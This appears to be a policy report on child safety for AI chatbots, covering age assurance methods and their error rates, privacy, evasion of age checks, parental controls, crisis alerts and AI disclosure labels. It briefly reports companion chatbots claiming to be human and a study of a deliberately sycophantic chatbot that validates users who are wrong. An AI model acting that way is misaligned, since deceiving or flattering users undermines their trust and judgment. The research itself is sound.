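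In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, or holds it against a phone that reads its chip. Software checks that the document is genuine and extracts the birth date. It often also compares the document's photo with a live selfie to confirm that the owner is present. Alternatively, the user logs in to a bank, phone company or government agency that already has their age on record and can pass it on. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) rates both methods as highly reliable.

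Most of the errors involve people who have no identity document. Germany, for example, requires people to hold one only from the age of 16. A 15-year-old without a document would fail an over-18 check anyway, but also can't prove that they are over 13. An adult without one stays on the minors' version unless the operator offers another way to prove age.

Many adults who have documents will also refuse to show them. Lueks and colleagues cite a British poll in which large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% said they would prove their age to use social media and 19% to use a dating app. People don't always do what they tell pollsters, but an operator that demands a document from everyone will probably lose some adults.

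### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation uses a selfie rather than a document. A neural network trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age from the selfie, and the provider can then delete the picture. Face recognition differs because it compares a face with a stored image to identify someone.

The largest public tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran age-estimation algorithms on millions of official photographs. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report the results, last updated in August 2025, in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. For people aged 18 to 24, the best algorithms were off by about two to three years on average. That error is too large to enforce a cutoff at exactly 18, so operators commonly set a higher "challenge age", such as 25. Anyone who looks 25 or older gets in, and everyone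 else has to prove their age another way.

Even with that margin, the choice of algorithm matters a lot. The best one misclassified 1.9% of 17-year-olds as 25 or older, and the worst misclassified 52%. The best algorithm made this error for only 0.1% of 14-year-olds, so the minors it lets through are mostly close to 18.

Because of this safety margin, the most accurate algorithms sent about 13% to 14% of adults to a second check. That figure gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, but many chatbots have a younger mix of users. The algorithm with the 1.9% error rate judged only 3% of 18-year-olds and 10% of 20-year-olds to be 25 or older. Nearly all the others would need a second check, so a chatbot popular with students would send far more than 14% of its adult users to one. Raising the challenge age to 28 cuts the share of 17-year-olds who pass from 1.9% to 0.7%, but sends 19% of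 adults to a second check.

Errors also differ by sex and origin. One of the more accurate algorithms, from Innovatrics, passed 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or older. It passed 2% of boys from the same region and no boys from Eastern Europe. An operator that looks only at a vendor's average will miss these differences.

Newer algorithms seem to be narrowing these gaps. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false-positive rate in May 2026 was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, for a challenge age of 25. The article doesn't give the ages of the people tested, so this rate may not be comparable with the 1.9% above.

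The Australian government funded a trial of age checks ahead of a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) covers the facial tests. The median check took about 40 seconds. The table gives the share of each age group that passed a gate set at exactly 16, with no safety margin.

| True age | Passed a 16+ gate |
|---|---|
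| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |

These results overstate how well the technology works because they leave out two providers that did consistently badly at this age gate. The trial also reports lower rejection rates for 16- and 17-year-olds in its text (8.5% and 2.6%) than in its table (13.9% and 8.7%). On either set of figures, a face scan barely distinguishes 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds.

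The Age Check Certification Scheme calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age limit. It recommends a buffer of two or three years around the threshold, and a second method for anyone whose estimate falls inside it. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* said the wider trial, of more than 60 technologies, showed that age assurance is effective and achievable. But according to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*, the group's chair resigned from the trial's advisory board over concerns about the trial's preliminary report. The group thought the report made claims that the evidence contradicted.

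The government's summary is fair for a system with a buffer and a good second check, but not for a face scan alone. The difference matters in California, where operators can turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds but not for younger children. An operator that relies on face scans would do better to give every minor the stricter setting than to try to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

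### Estimating age from a voice

Young children tend to talk to chatbots rather than type, so operators might try to recognise them by voice. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of 278 children under 13 to general-purpose AI models that accept audio and asked each model whether the speaker was over 13. Between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and the recording.

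OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview had both the best audio results, on clips of about 30 seconds, and the worst, on clips of about six seconds. Results from transcripts were even worse. Given only the words of the longer clips, both that model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13. Many voice products convert speech to text before the model receives it, which discards the most useful evidence of age.

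An age check with a low error rate can still let many children through if they can keep retrying. In one part of the study, Gemini wrongly judged a child to be over 13 in only 6.1% of its answers. But the researchers had asked about each child 27 times, with different background noises, and 68% of the children passed at least once. A product that lets a child keep retrying has an error rate closer to 68%.

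The reported error rate also depends on how the operator treats refusals to answer. The 42.5% error rate on the six-second clips counts only actual answers. It falls to 14.7% if the product treats a refusal as a sign that the user is a child, and rises to 80.1% if it treats a refusal as a pass. OpenAI later replaced this model with one that refused every such question about one set of recordings. An operator's tests on the old model would not have shown how the new one would behave.

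Ordinary software faults can do as much damage as a weak model. A bug in one version of a Google software library garbled the audio before it reached Gemini, which still gave confident answers with no sign of an error. Gemini estimated the children's ages at 36.8 on average, when their actual average was 7.4, and described their voices as mature and adult. The researchers recommend testing the whole path from microphone to decision, not just the model.

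The error rate fell below 3% in ten of twelve tests when the researchers asked the model two questions and counted a child as passing only if the model both said the speaker was over 13 and estimated an age of at least 13. But the study included no adults, so it can't show how many adults this stricter rule would wrongly flag as children, and a model that called everyone a child would have had a perfect score. The models tested are also older than today's best, which may do better.

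### Predicting age from behaviour

An operator can also look for signs of age in how someone uses an account. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out this method in ChatGPT on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals including the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age. If the system estimates that an account may belong to someone under 18, it switches the account to a version for teenagers, even if the user gave an adult's birth date at sign-up.

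Estimating age from behaviour is attractive mainly because most users never notice it. It can also identify a child who lied about their age at sign-up. But behaviour is ambiguous. A teacher who spends every evening preparing eighth-grade worksheets may look much like an eighth-grader. A new account also gives the operator little evidence, so the operator has to choose which version of the chatbot to show until it has more.

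Some adults have ended up in the teenage version of ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes their frustration and their worry that correcting the mistake would invade their privacy. OpenAI says on its help page that the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate, so complaints are the main public evidence. We can't tell from them how common the mistake is, and a child mistaken for an adult is unlikely to complain. Stewart and colleagues note that Meta has also built age prediction into its products.

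An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can appeal through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

### Age signals and cryptographic proofs

Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as Eichen and Leong describe it, the device's operating system, rather than the chatbot, collects the user's age when someone sets up an account on the device. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request an age signal. The signal places the user in one of four brackets: adults, 16- and 17-year-olds, 13- to 15-year-olds, and younger children. Once a developer has the signal, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range.

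An age signal from the operating system is about as easy for the user as a check can be, since one answer serves every app. The operating system has to collect an age but doesn't have to check it, so the signal's accuracy depends on who enters the age. A parent setting up a nine-year-old's tablet will probably enter the right one, but a 15-year-old setting up a second-hand phone may not. The age is also tied to the account on the device, so a child who borrows a parent's phone counts as an adult.

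The signal also may not reach a chatbot that someone opens in a web browser. In that case, operators must reasonably determine that a user isn't a minor, and California's attorney general is writing rules for how to do so. Under the May 2026 draft, operators could use facial estimation, government identification or cryptographic proofs. They couldn't rely on self-declaration, such as an age typed into a website, though an age entered when setting up a phone may count.

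A cryptographic proof can show that a user is over 18 without revealing anything else. It typically works like this:

1. A trusted issuer, such as a government agency or a bank, checks the user's age once.
2. The issuer puts a digitally signed credential containing the birth date on the user's phone.
3. The chatbot asks the phone whether the user is over 18.
4. The phone uses the credential to compute a proof that an issuer has signed a birth date at least 18 years in the past.
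5. The chatbot checks the proof against the issuer's public key, a published number that anyone can use to test the signature.

The phone proves a statement about the user's age without sending the user's name or birth date. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof because the recipient learns only that the statement is true. In a well-designed system, the issuer doesn't find out which chatbot requested the proof, and two chatbots can't tell that they have dealt with the same person.

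The answer is as accurate as the issuer's original check, but it proves only that the phone holds an adult's credential. An older brother can unlock his phone and hand it to a younger sibling. Strong anonymity also makes it harder to notice when fifty children are using one adult's credential. People without documents still can't get a credential. In the Australian trial, age estimates were judged too uncertain to turn into reusable credentials, so a face scan can't easily replace the documents.

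### What the errors cost

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million accounts and minors hold 10% of them. A classifier that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would find 9 million minors, miss 1 million and flag 4.5 million adults. Even with a 5% error rate for adults, a third of the flagged accounts would belong to them, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If minors held only 2% of the accounts, adults would make up 73% of those flagged.

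Suppose the operator chooses a stricter setting that catches 97% of minors and flags 15% of adults. This setting misses only 300,000 minors but flags 13.5 million adults. It flags about 13 more adults for each additional minor it finds.

An appeal makes many of these errors less serious. The table shows the results, in millions of accounts, under the assumption that 80% of wrongly flagged adults prove their age with a document, the rest can't or don't bother to, and 5% of flagged minors get through with an adult's document. It includes the two options that involve no check.

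| Setting | Adults flagged | Adults who upload a document | Adults left in the minors' version | Minors in the adult version after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult version for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 90% of minors, 5% of adults | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| 97% of minors, 15% of adults | 13.5 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 0.79 |
| Minors' version for everyone, no appeals | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

With appeals, most wrongly flagged adults lose a few minutes and some privacy instead of features, which makes a strict setting easier to defend. But appeals also let some minors into the adult version. With appeals, the strict setting leaves about half as many minors there as the looser one does, compared with less than a third as many without appeals. Users also upload 7.2 million more documents under the strict setting.

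Appeals correct only one kind of error, because an adult stuck in the minors' version has a reason to complain and a 12-year-old with the adult version doesn't. An operator that judges its classifier by complaints will therefore tend to make it too lenient. Researchers also offer little guidance on how to run appeals well. Ma and colleagues found that the literature rarely identifies who is responsible when a check wrongly excludes a child, or what the child can do about it.

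How strict the age classifier should be depends mostly on how much worse the minors' version is. If that version only removes romantic role-play, most adults wrongly flagged as minors will hardly notice, and a strict classifier does little harm. If it ends every session after an hour, as California's defaults will, 2.7 million wrongly flagged adults will have good reason to complain.

A provider can also check no one's age and give everybody the minors' version. This covers every minor, requires no age data and can't misclassify anyone. It may well be the best choice for a homework helper that doesn't need memory or late-night sessions. For a general-purpose assistant, it restricts 90 million adults to protect 10 million minors, and some of both groups will move to a less restricted product.

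### The privacy objection

Any age check that everyone must pass collects evidence about adults in order to protect children. Lueks and colleagues point out that an identity document contains far more than an age, and that whoever checks it usually learns all of it, often along with a photo or video of the owner. A leak can expose people to identity theft. If a bank or agency vouches for the user instead, it may learn which services that person visits. Lueks and colleagues also dispute that facial estimation is privacy-friendly, because a face is sensitive data that the company usually didn't have before.

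Chatbots make the loss of anonymity more serious. Someone might readily show a passport to buy wine but hesitate to show it before asking a chatbot about an abusive husband or a drug habit. Even if the operator never connects the document to the conversation, fear of that connection could keep people from asking.

Companies reply that they delete the evidence quickly. Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days of verification, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age prediction. Deletion makes a breach much smaller. If the 10.8 million documents in the strict example arrived evenly over a year, a seven-day limit would leave about 200,000 on file at any time. But outsiders can seldom verify deletion, so users have to trust the companies. Most providers in the Australian trial kept no biometric data, but Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible*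 reports a finding that some were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace people's checks.

Cryptographic proofs and age signals are better ways to find out a user's age, because data that an operator never receives can't leak from its servers. A proof still requires an issuer to see a document once, though a bank or passport office has usually done so already. An age signal requires no document, but every app that requests it receives the user's age range, such as 13 to 15, which a dishonest developer could misuse.

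The public ranks the methods slightly differently from privacy experts. In an Australian study that Lueks and colleagues cite, two-thirds of adults were comfortable showing an official ID to prove their age online, but about 38% were comfortable sharing a face scan or voice print. Tokens that confirm a user's age without revealing anything else were the most popular method in every age group.

The objection is therefore strong against demanding documents or selfies from everyone, but much weaker against signals and proofs. An operator can reduce the intrusion by checking in stages, so that most adults never have to show a document. It can accept an age signal where there is one, use prediction or a face scan where there isn't, and ask for a document only when an adult disputes the result.

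### How people get round the checks

Other parts of the internet already have strict age rules. Britain requires pornography sites to confirm that users are adults, and Australia's social media ban took effect in December 2025. Lueks and colleagues cite reports that some minors got round early systems, and surveys in which people expect teenagers to use fake IDs, stolen logins or VPNs. A VPN routes a connection through another place, so a website may not detect that a local rule applies. Chatbot operators in the US face the same problem on a smaller scale, because a teenager in New York can use a VPN to appear to be in a state that requires no check.

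This shows that evasion happens, but not how many minors manage it. Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST had to guess when they compared algorithms. They assumed that 60% of 17-year-olds would try to get past an over-18 check but only about 1% of 13-year-olds would, and they called the model ad hoc. If the real pattern is similar, a check that determined 17-year-olds can defeat may still keep out most younger children, who need more protection.

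Camera checks are easier to fool on computers than on phones. McIlroy-Young (2025), in *The Folly of AI for Age Verification*, argues that software can pose as a webcam and feed the check a synthetic face, whereas modern phone cameras have cryptographic protection against this. The paper contains no new measurements, and vendors in the Australian trial were working on defences. The weakness still matters for operators in California, because a browser on a computer is also where the age signal may be missing.

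McIlroy-Young also expects poor cameras and lighting to cause more failures among users who can't afford better equipment. An operator that responds to evasion by rejecting every doubtful picture will therefore turn away more low-income adults, along with the people trying to evade the check.

Limiting retries is a cheaper way to make facial age checks harder to fool. Age estimates for the same face vary from one picture to the next. In a one-minute video of a NIST researcher, the estimates changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. A 16-year-old with unlimited attempts can keep trying different expressions and glasses until one picture passes. If the operator allows two attempts and then asks for other evidence, the 16-year-old loses most of that advantage.

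## Setting up accounts for minors

An operator that knows a user is a minor can keep them out, give them a restricted version or let a parent decide. Character.AI excludes minors from its main feature, while ChatGPT combines restrictions with parental controls.

### Keeping minors out

In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chats between under-18s and its AI characters by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it would limit teenagers to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit.

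Character AI removed unscripted, one-to-one conversation for teenagers but left their accounts open. It promised them other ways to use the characters, such as making videos and stories. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* describes some that already existed, including ready-made storylines that a user can step into and a tool that makes two characters interact. These keep much of the entertainment without the kind of conversation that is most likely to turn into a relationship.

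Teenagers had four weeks to adjust, while some Chinese users who lost their personas in July 2026 had ten days. A gradual cut seems kinder to someone who relies on a character every evening, but we don't know whether it helped.

Nobody seems to have published figures on where the teenagers went either. Some presumably stayed for the stories, while others probably moved to another app or claimed to be adults. While Character.AI was preparing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users entered their own birth dates and could easily give false ones. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar questions about the planned age check, though child safety advocates praised the decision.

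Banning minors from a chatbot may leave teenagers who lie about their age worse off than before. Character.AI used to offer under-18s a version with restricted chat features, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. A 15-year-old who now passes as an adult gets the adult version instead. A ban therefore needs a stronger age check than a restricted version does, because it gives minors more reason to lie.

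### Restricting by default

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version of ChatGPT, on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. It uses the same underlying model as regular ChatGPT. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, describes the settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for these accounts.

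Some of these features change the chatbot's answers, for example by telling it not to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Others are aimed at the user, such as break reminders and a warning before a teenager uploads a sensitive image.

The case for each protective default depends on the feature or habit it limits. Memory lets a chatbot pick up yesterday's conversation about a break-up, which makes it feel like someone who knows the user. In Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*, Josh Golin of Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, calls memory one of ChatGPT's "most attachment-driving design features." A push notification such as "How did the test go?" can restart a conversation that a teenager had finished. Late-night use takes time from sleep and happens when few other people are awake to talk to.

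There is little direct evidence for these defaults. Engadget also cites a Drexel University study that identified personalisation and memory as features that make it harder for young people to break away from a chatbot. That supports Golin's argument, but it doesn't show that teenagers become less attached when memory is off. Switching memory off also makes a chatbot less useful as a tutor, because it can't remember which equations a student got wrong last week.

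ChatGPT's defaults are mostly permissive. The table summarises the eleven settings a linked parent can change, as listed in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| Setting | Default | Starts in the more restrictive position? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Yes |
| Use of saved memories | On, though off in some regions | Usually not |
| Use of conversations to improve models | On | No |
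| Health features | On where available | No |
| Voice mode; image generation | On | No |
| Internet access for code; built-in web browser | On | No |
| Study mode; scheduled study hours | Off | No |
| Quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT | Off | No |

Only the filter for sensitive content reliably defaults to the more restrictive setting. Memory is usually on by default, late-night use is unrestricted, and the list has no setting for push notifications to the teenager. From July 2027, California will require operators to turn push notifications off by default for all minors and memory off by default for those under 16. ChatGPT will probably count as a companion chatbot there, in which case OpenAI will have to change at least the memory default.

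Defaults also protect only the users whom the operator recognises as minors. Common Sense Media registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI's age prediction partly relies on how long an account has existed, so it might do better on older accounts. But saying "I'm 13" is about as clear a signal as an operator can expect from a user.

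Some restrictions are also easy to bypass. During study hours, new chats start in a mode that guides students towards an answer instead of giving it. Testers could leave this mode by deleting the "@study" prefix from their message, or skip the tutoring by clicking "Show me the answer".

OpenAI's own figures are more favourable. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) carries a Reuters report that users with access to the teenage version sent more messages about education. But OpenAI launched that version in mid-August, just before many schools went back, so homework could explain the increase if the comparison is with the weeks before the launch.

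Common Sense Media made a more direct comparison by running the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but some other protections got worse, even though the new version was presented as safer.

### Handing control to parents

ChatGPT's parental controls, which date from September 2025, work by linking two accounts:

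1. The parent or the teenager sends an invitation by email or phone number.
2. The other person accepts it.
3. The parent can then change the settings in the table, and the teenager can't change them back.
4. OpenAI starts sending the parent safety alerts, though it may take a few hours to activate them.
5. Either person can end the link at any time. If the teenager does so, OpenAI tells the parent.

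A linked parent can't read conversations or see when the teenager is using ChatGPT. The link therefore depends on the teenager's continued cooperation, and gives the teenager some privacy in return. It ends automatically once OpenAI's system identifies the user as 18 or older, so a mistaken age estimate would remove the parent's settings and alerts along with the other teenage protections. OpenAI notifies the parent when the link ends.

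Dawan Africa reported in August 2026 that Meta had announced a supervision feature that will let parents monitor how their teenagers interact with its assistant, Meta AI. That same month, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. China's rules entitle parents to summaries of use and require providers to let parents restrict spending, according to Latham & Watkins.

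Giving parents more information about a minor's chats helps those who want to know whether their 13-year-old has an AI boyfriend, but it also makes the chatbot less useful to a teenager with a question they can't ask at home. A summary of topics is a compromise, but even a topic such as "sexual health" can reveal a lot.

### How many families use the controls?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the share of teenagers who have a linked parent. The closest figures are for Instagram tools that teenagers turn on themselves. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that internal documents shown to jurors in August 2026 put adoption at 1.8% for Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night.

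When Meta launched Take a Break in 2021, it announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. If that figure and the adoption rate hold for the same users, about 18 in every 1,000 teenagers turned the feature on and at least 16 kept it on. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted in court that Meta hadn't disclosed the low adoption. He couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed how many teenage accounts have parental controls turned on.

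Parental controls rely on parents, who have more reason than teenagers to limit a teenager's chatbot use but first have to know about it. English News in Levels' *Parents Misjudge Teens AI Use* (2026) describes a Pew survey of 1,458 American teenagers and their parents, in which 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots but only 51% of parents believed their child did. So at least a fifth of the teenagers who used chatbots had a parent who didn't think they did or wasn't sure. Those parents are unlikely to look for ChatGPT's parental controls.

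Mosseri and a former Meta data scientist, George Volichenko, disagree about why so few teenagers used the Instagram tools. "Most teens didn't want it," Mosseri said of Take a Break, in testimony quoted by The Jerusalem Post. Volichenko blamed the feature's being off by default. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* that Volichenko's team wanted to turn it on automatically for younger teenagers, because people are far more likely to use something they would have to switch off. Meta's leadership refused because of the effect on how long and how often people used its products. The company has since turned the feature on by default for teenagers.

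Both explanations may be right, since few people bother to switch on something they don't want. But Meta's refusal suggests that the company expected the default to reduce use, which it wouldn't if teenagers ignored the reminders or turned them off. This is only indirect evidence that a protective default changes behaviour, and it comes from a witness in a lawsuit. It also doesn't show that the teenagers would have been happier or slept more.

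### Bans, defaults and parental choice

Critics of bans focus on what teenagers would lose. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that bans cut children off from beneficial tools and that parental controls can fit each family's needs much better. OpenAI, which has an interest in keeping its teenage users, also argues for access with safeguards.

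The argument against excluding teenagers is strong for general-purpose assistants. Teenagers in the Pew survey often used chatbots to look things up, do research and get help with maths and writing, and OpenAI puts teenagers' average use of ChatGPT at under 15 minutes a day. Excluding them all would take away a lot of homework help to protect the much smaller number who use ChatGPT heavily for company. The argument is weaker for a product such as Character.AI, where the main attraction is conversation with invented characters and teenagers who lose access can still get homework help elsewhere.

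Critics also warn that bans push teenagers towards less careful products. This probably happens to some extent, but the same is true of parental controls. A teenager whose parent has set quiet hours on ChatGPT can open another chatbot at midnight. Without figures on how many teenagers switch, neither side can claim much support from this argument.

Supporters of stronger rules reply that optional controls protect few people. Common Sense Media says that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. The Instagram figures and the Pew survey both make this plausible. Ambrose wants controls that are easier to find and understand, along with a "child flag" that parents would set once on a device and apps would have to check for. That would save parents a lot of work, but the flag would also be optional, so it wouldn't protect children whose parents never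 set it.

The two sides are partly arguing about different policies. Ambrose's objection to blanket bans doesn't apply to a restricted version that parents can loosen, and the low use of controls doesn't show that minors should have no chatbot. For a general-purpose assistant, the best choice is probably to start with memory and push notifications off and let parents turn them on. Attentive families can then adjust the settings, while children whose parents have never heard of the product still get some protection.

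This disadvantages teenagers whose parents are absent or uninterested, because nobody will turn memory back on for them. California's exception for 16- and 17-year-olds reduces the problem for the students most likely to need a tutor that remembers past sessions.

### When to tell a parent

Of the parental controls, notification may matter most in an emergency. When ChatGPT's software flags a conversation that suggests self-harm or disordered eating, trained reviewers assess it. If they find a serious concern, OpenAI contacts the linked parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert briefly describes the type of concern but does not include the conversation. OpenAI also tells parents if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Its head of youth and families told Engadget that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt.

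Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's parent alerts often failed. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Overall, 450 prompts triggered two alerts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

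Two in 450 isn't the system's success rate, because one conversation can contain many prompts and not every prompt calls for an alert. OpenAI also objected that much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. Even if OpenAI is right about most of the accounts, a parent who links accounts after a frightening evening may not get alerts that night.

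More sensitive alerts would catch more emergencies but raise more false alarms. OpenAI accepted this trade-off when it introduced the alerts, saying in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its announcement, that it would rather alert a parent when there is no real danger than stay silent. In most families, a false alarm leads to an awkward conversation.

Some teenagers, though, are in danger from their parents. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot that he wants to die because his father beats him. An alert to the father could lead to another beating, even if the reviewers judged the suicide risk correctly. A girl whose parents would throw her out for being gay faces a similar problem if an alert leads them to search her phone. Leaving the conversation out of the alert helps, but a parent can still demand an explanation.

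The teenager's right to refuse the link also offers limited protection, since a controlling parent can insist on it and will be told if the teenager later unlinks. OpenAI lets each teenager link to only one parent at a time, so if the violent parent has that link, the other parent gets no alerts. OpenAI's help page describes no exception for a teenager who names the linked parent as the threat, although a reviewer reading the conversation would be well placed to notice.

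The law doesn't always require operators to risk alerting a dangerous parent. Eichen and Leong explain that under California's new law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm can either alert a linked parent or offer the child a direct route to a crisis line, such as the US national line, 988. An operator can therefore choose the crisis line when the parent seems dangerous. China's rules require providers to contact a guardian or an emergency contact when a user's life is at risk, which at least allows them to contact someone other than a parent.

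OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult choose one person for the company to notify about a serious concern involving suicide, but teenagers can't use it. Letting them name an aunt or a school counsellor would help those who can't safely turn to a parent. The operator would need to confirm that the contact was an adult, because some teenagers would name a friend.

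## Telling users that they are talking to an AI

The state laws will require most operators to show AI disclosures and reminders, whether or not these messages work. Operators can still choose the placement, some of the wording and much of the timing.

The choice between a single notice and repeated reminders depends on their purpose. A single notice at the start may be enough to prevent users from mistaking the chatbot for a person. Legislators require reminders mainly to keep users who already know it's a machine from becoming too attached to it or too easily swayed by it, but the evidence that reminders do this is poor.

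### Preventing deception

A notice prevents deception only if the user would otherwise have mistaken the chatbot for a person. Few adults make this mistake with a text chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 British adults who they had just been talking to. Between 98% and 99% correctly said an AI chatbot, even in the group that had seen no label. Almost 30% of that group falsely remembered seeing a label.

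The participants were adults typing into an online survey. A notice is more useful when the AI speaks fluently over the phone or the user is a young child. Even then, one clear notice at the start is usually enough, because people who learn that they are talking to a machine tend not to forget it within an hour.

It's harder to prevent deception when the chatbot contradicts the notice. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, quotes exchanges from November 2026 in which someone asked companion chatbots whether they were human. One character on Character.AI answered "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, claimed to be "quite human". Most adults will take this as part of the role-play, but a child may not. The operator can train the model to step out of character when someone sincerely asks. It can also show the notice again whenever the question comes up, which is better timing than a fixed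 schedule because the user has just expressed doubt.

An AI disclosure also does not correct other false beliefs. A user may know that "Dr Lena" is a program and still assume that a licensed therapist supervises it. The state laws address this separately. Tobey and colleagues list rules against misrepresenting licensed professional services among the laws' common themes.

### How reminders are supposed to limit attachment

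The case for reminders as a protection against attachment and influence assumes a chain of four steps:

1. The user notices the reminder.
2. It brings back to mind that the chatbot is a machine.
3. The user trusts the chatbot less, or feels less close to it.
4. The user acts differently, for example by ignoring bad advice or calling a friend.

Users seem to notice AI labels, at least at first. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of the people who saw a prominent AI label recalled it afterwards. People may stop reading a label they have seen every day for months, but the experiment covered only one short conversation and so couldn't test this.

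The second step is more doubtful, because most users haven't forgotten that they are talking to an AI. *Beyond humanism*, an article about relations between people and chatbots, describes how users who know they are talking to a computer can still feel that they are talking to "someone". Reminding them may not weaken that feeling.

Labels change people's reactions when they correct a mistaken belief. According to USC, where Yin, Jia and Wakslak worked, their study *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) found that people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a replication in which AI wrote every reply but the researchers randomly labelled some as human. Participants rated those replies as more empathetic. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical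 advice*, readers also rated advice labelled "human" as more empathetic than advice labelled "AI". The average ratings differed by 0.27 standard deviations (d = 0.27), and researchers conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small.

All these experiments compare believing that a person wrote the words with believing that a machine did. Users of companion chatbots rarely believe at the start that a person is writing, so most have no such belief to lose. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also notes that in one such experiment, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when both were accurately labeled, because the AI's replies were better to begin with, which offset the effect of the AI label.

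### The 2026 warning-label trial

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the third and fourth steps most directly. It builds on *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found that people became less willing to repair a conflict after discussing it with a flattering chatbot. The new trial tested whether a warning would help.

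The researchers recruited 2,800 people online and analysed results from 2,610. Each participant had been through a real dispute similar to one of four scenarios, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Participants discussed their own dispute with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, was equally sycophantic for everyone, with instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

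Only the banner above the chat differed, and it stayed on screen throughout. One group saw no banner. The other three saw these:

- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label disclosed that the chatbot was AI and added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label repeated the sycophancy warning and added that this behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

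The basic label had no statistically significant effect on anything the researchers measured. Its effects on how people saw the chatbot were all smaller than 0.08.

The two explicit warnings did make people think less of the chatbot. Moral trust, which concerns the chatbot's ethics, fell by 0.18 with the sycophancy label and 0.16 with the impact label. Trust in its competence fell by 0.11 with either label, and so did its perceived objectivity. People also said they were less likely to use it again, by 0.15 and 0.11 respectively. But neither warning significantly changed how understood, validated and cared for they felt.

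The warnings also had no significant effect on whether participants thought they had been in the right or on their willingness to make amends, the two outcomes that matter most for the dispute. The researchers measured willingness to make amends by asking participants whether they should apologise, do something to improve matters and change something about themselves.

### Which null results rule out a small effect?

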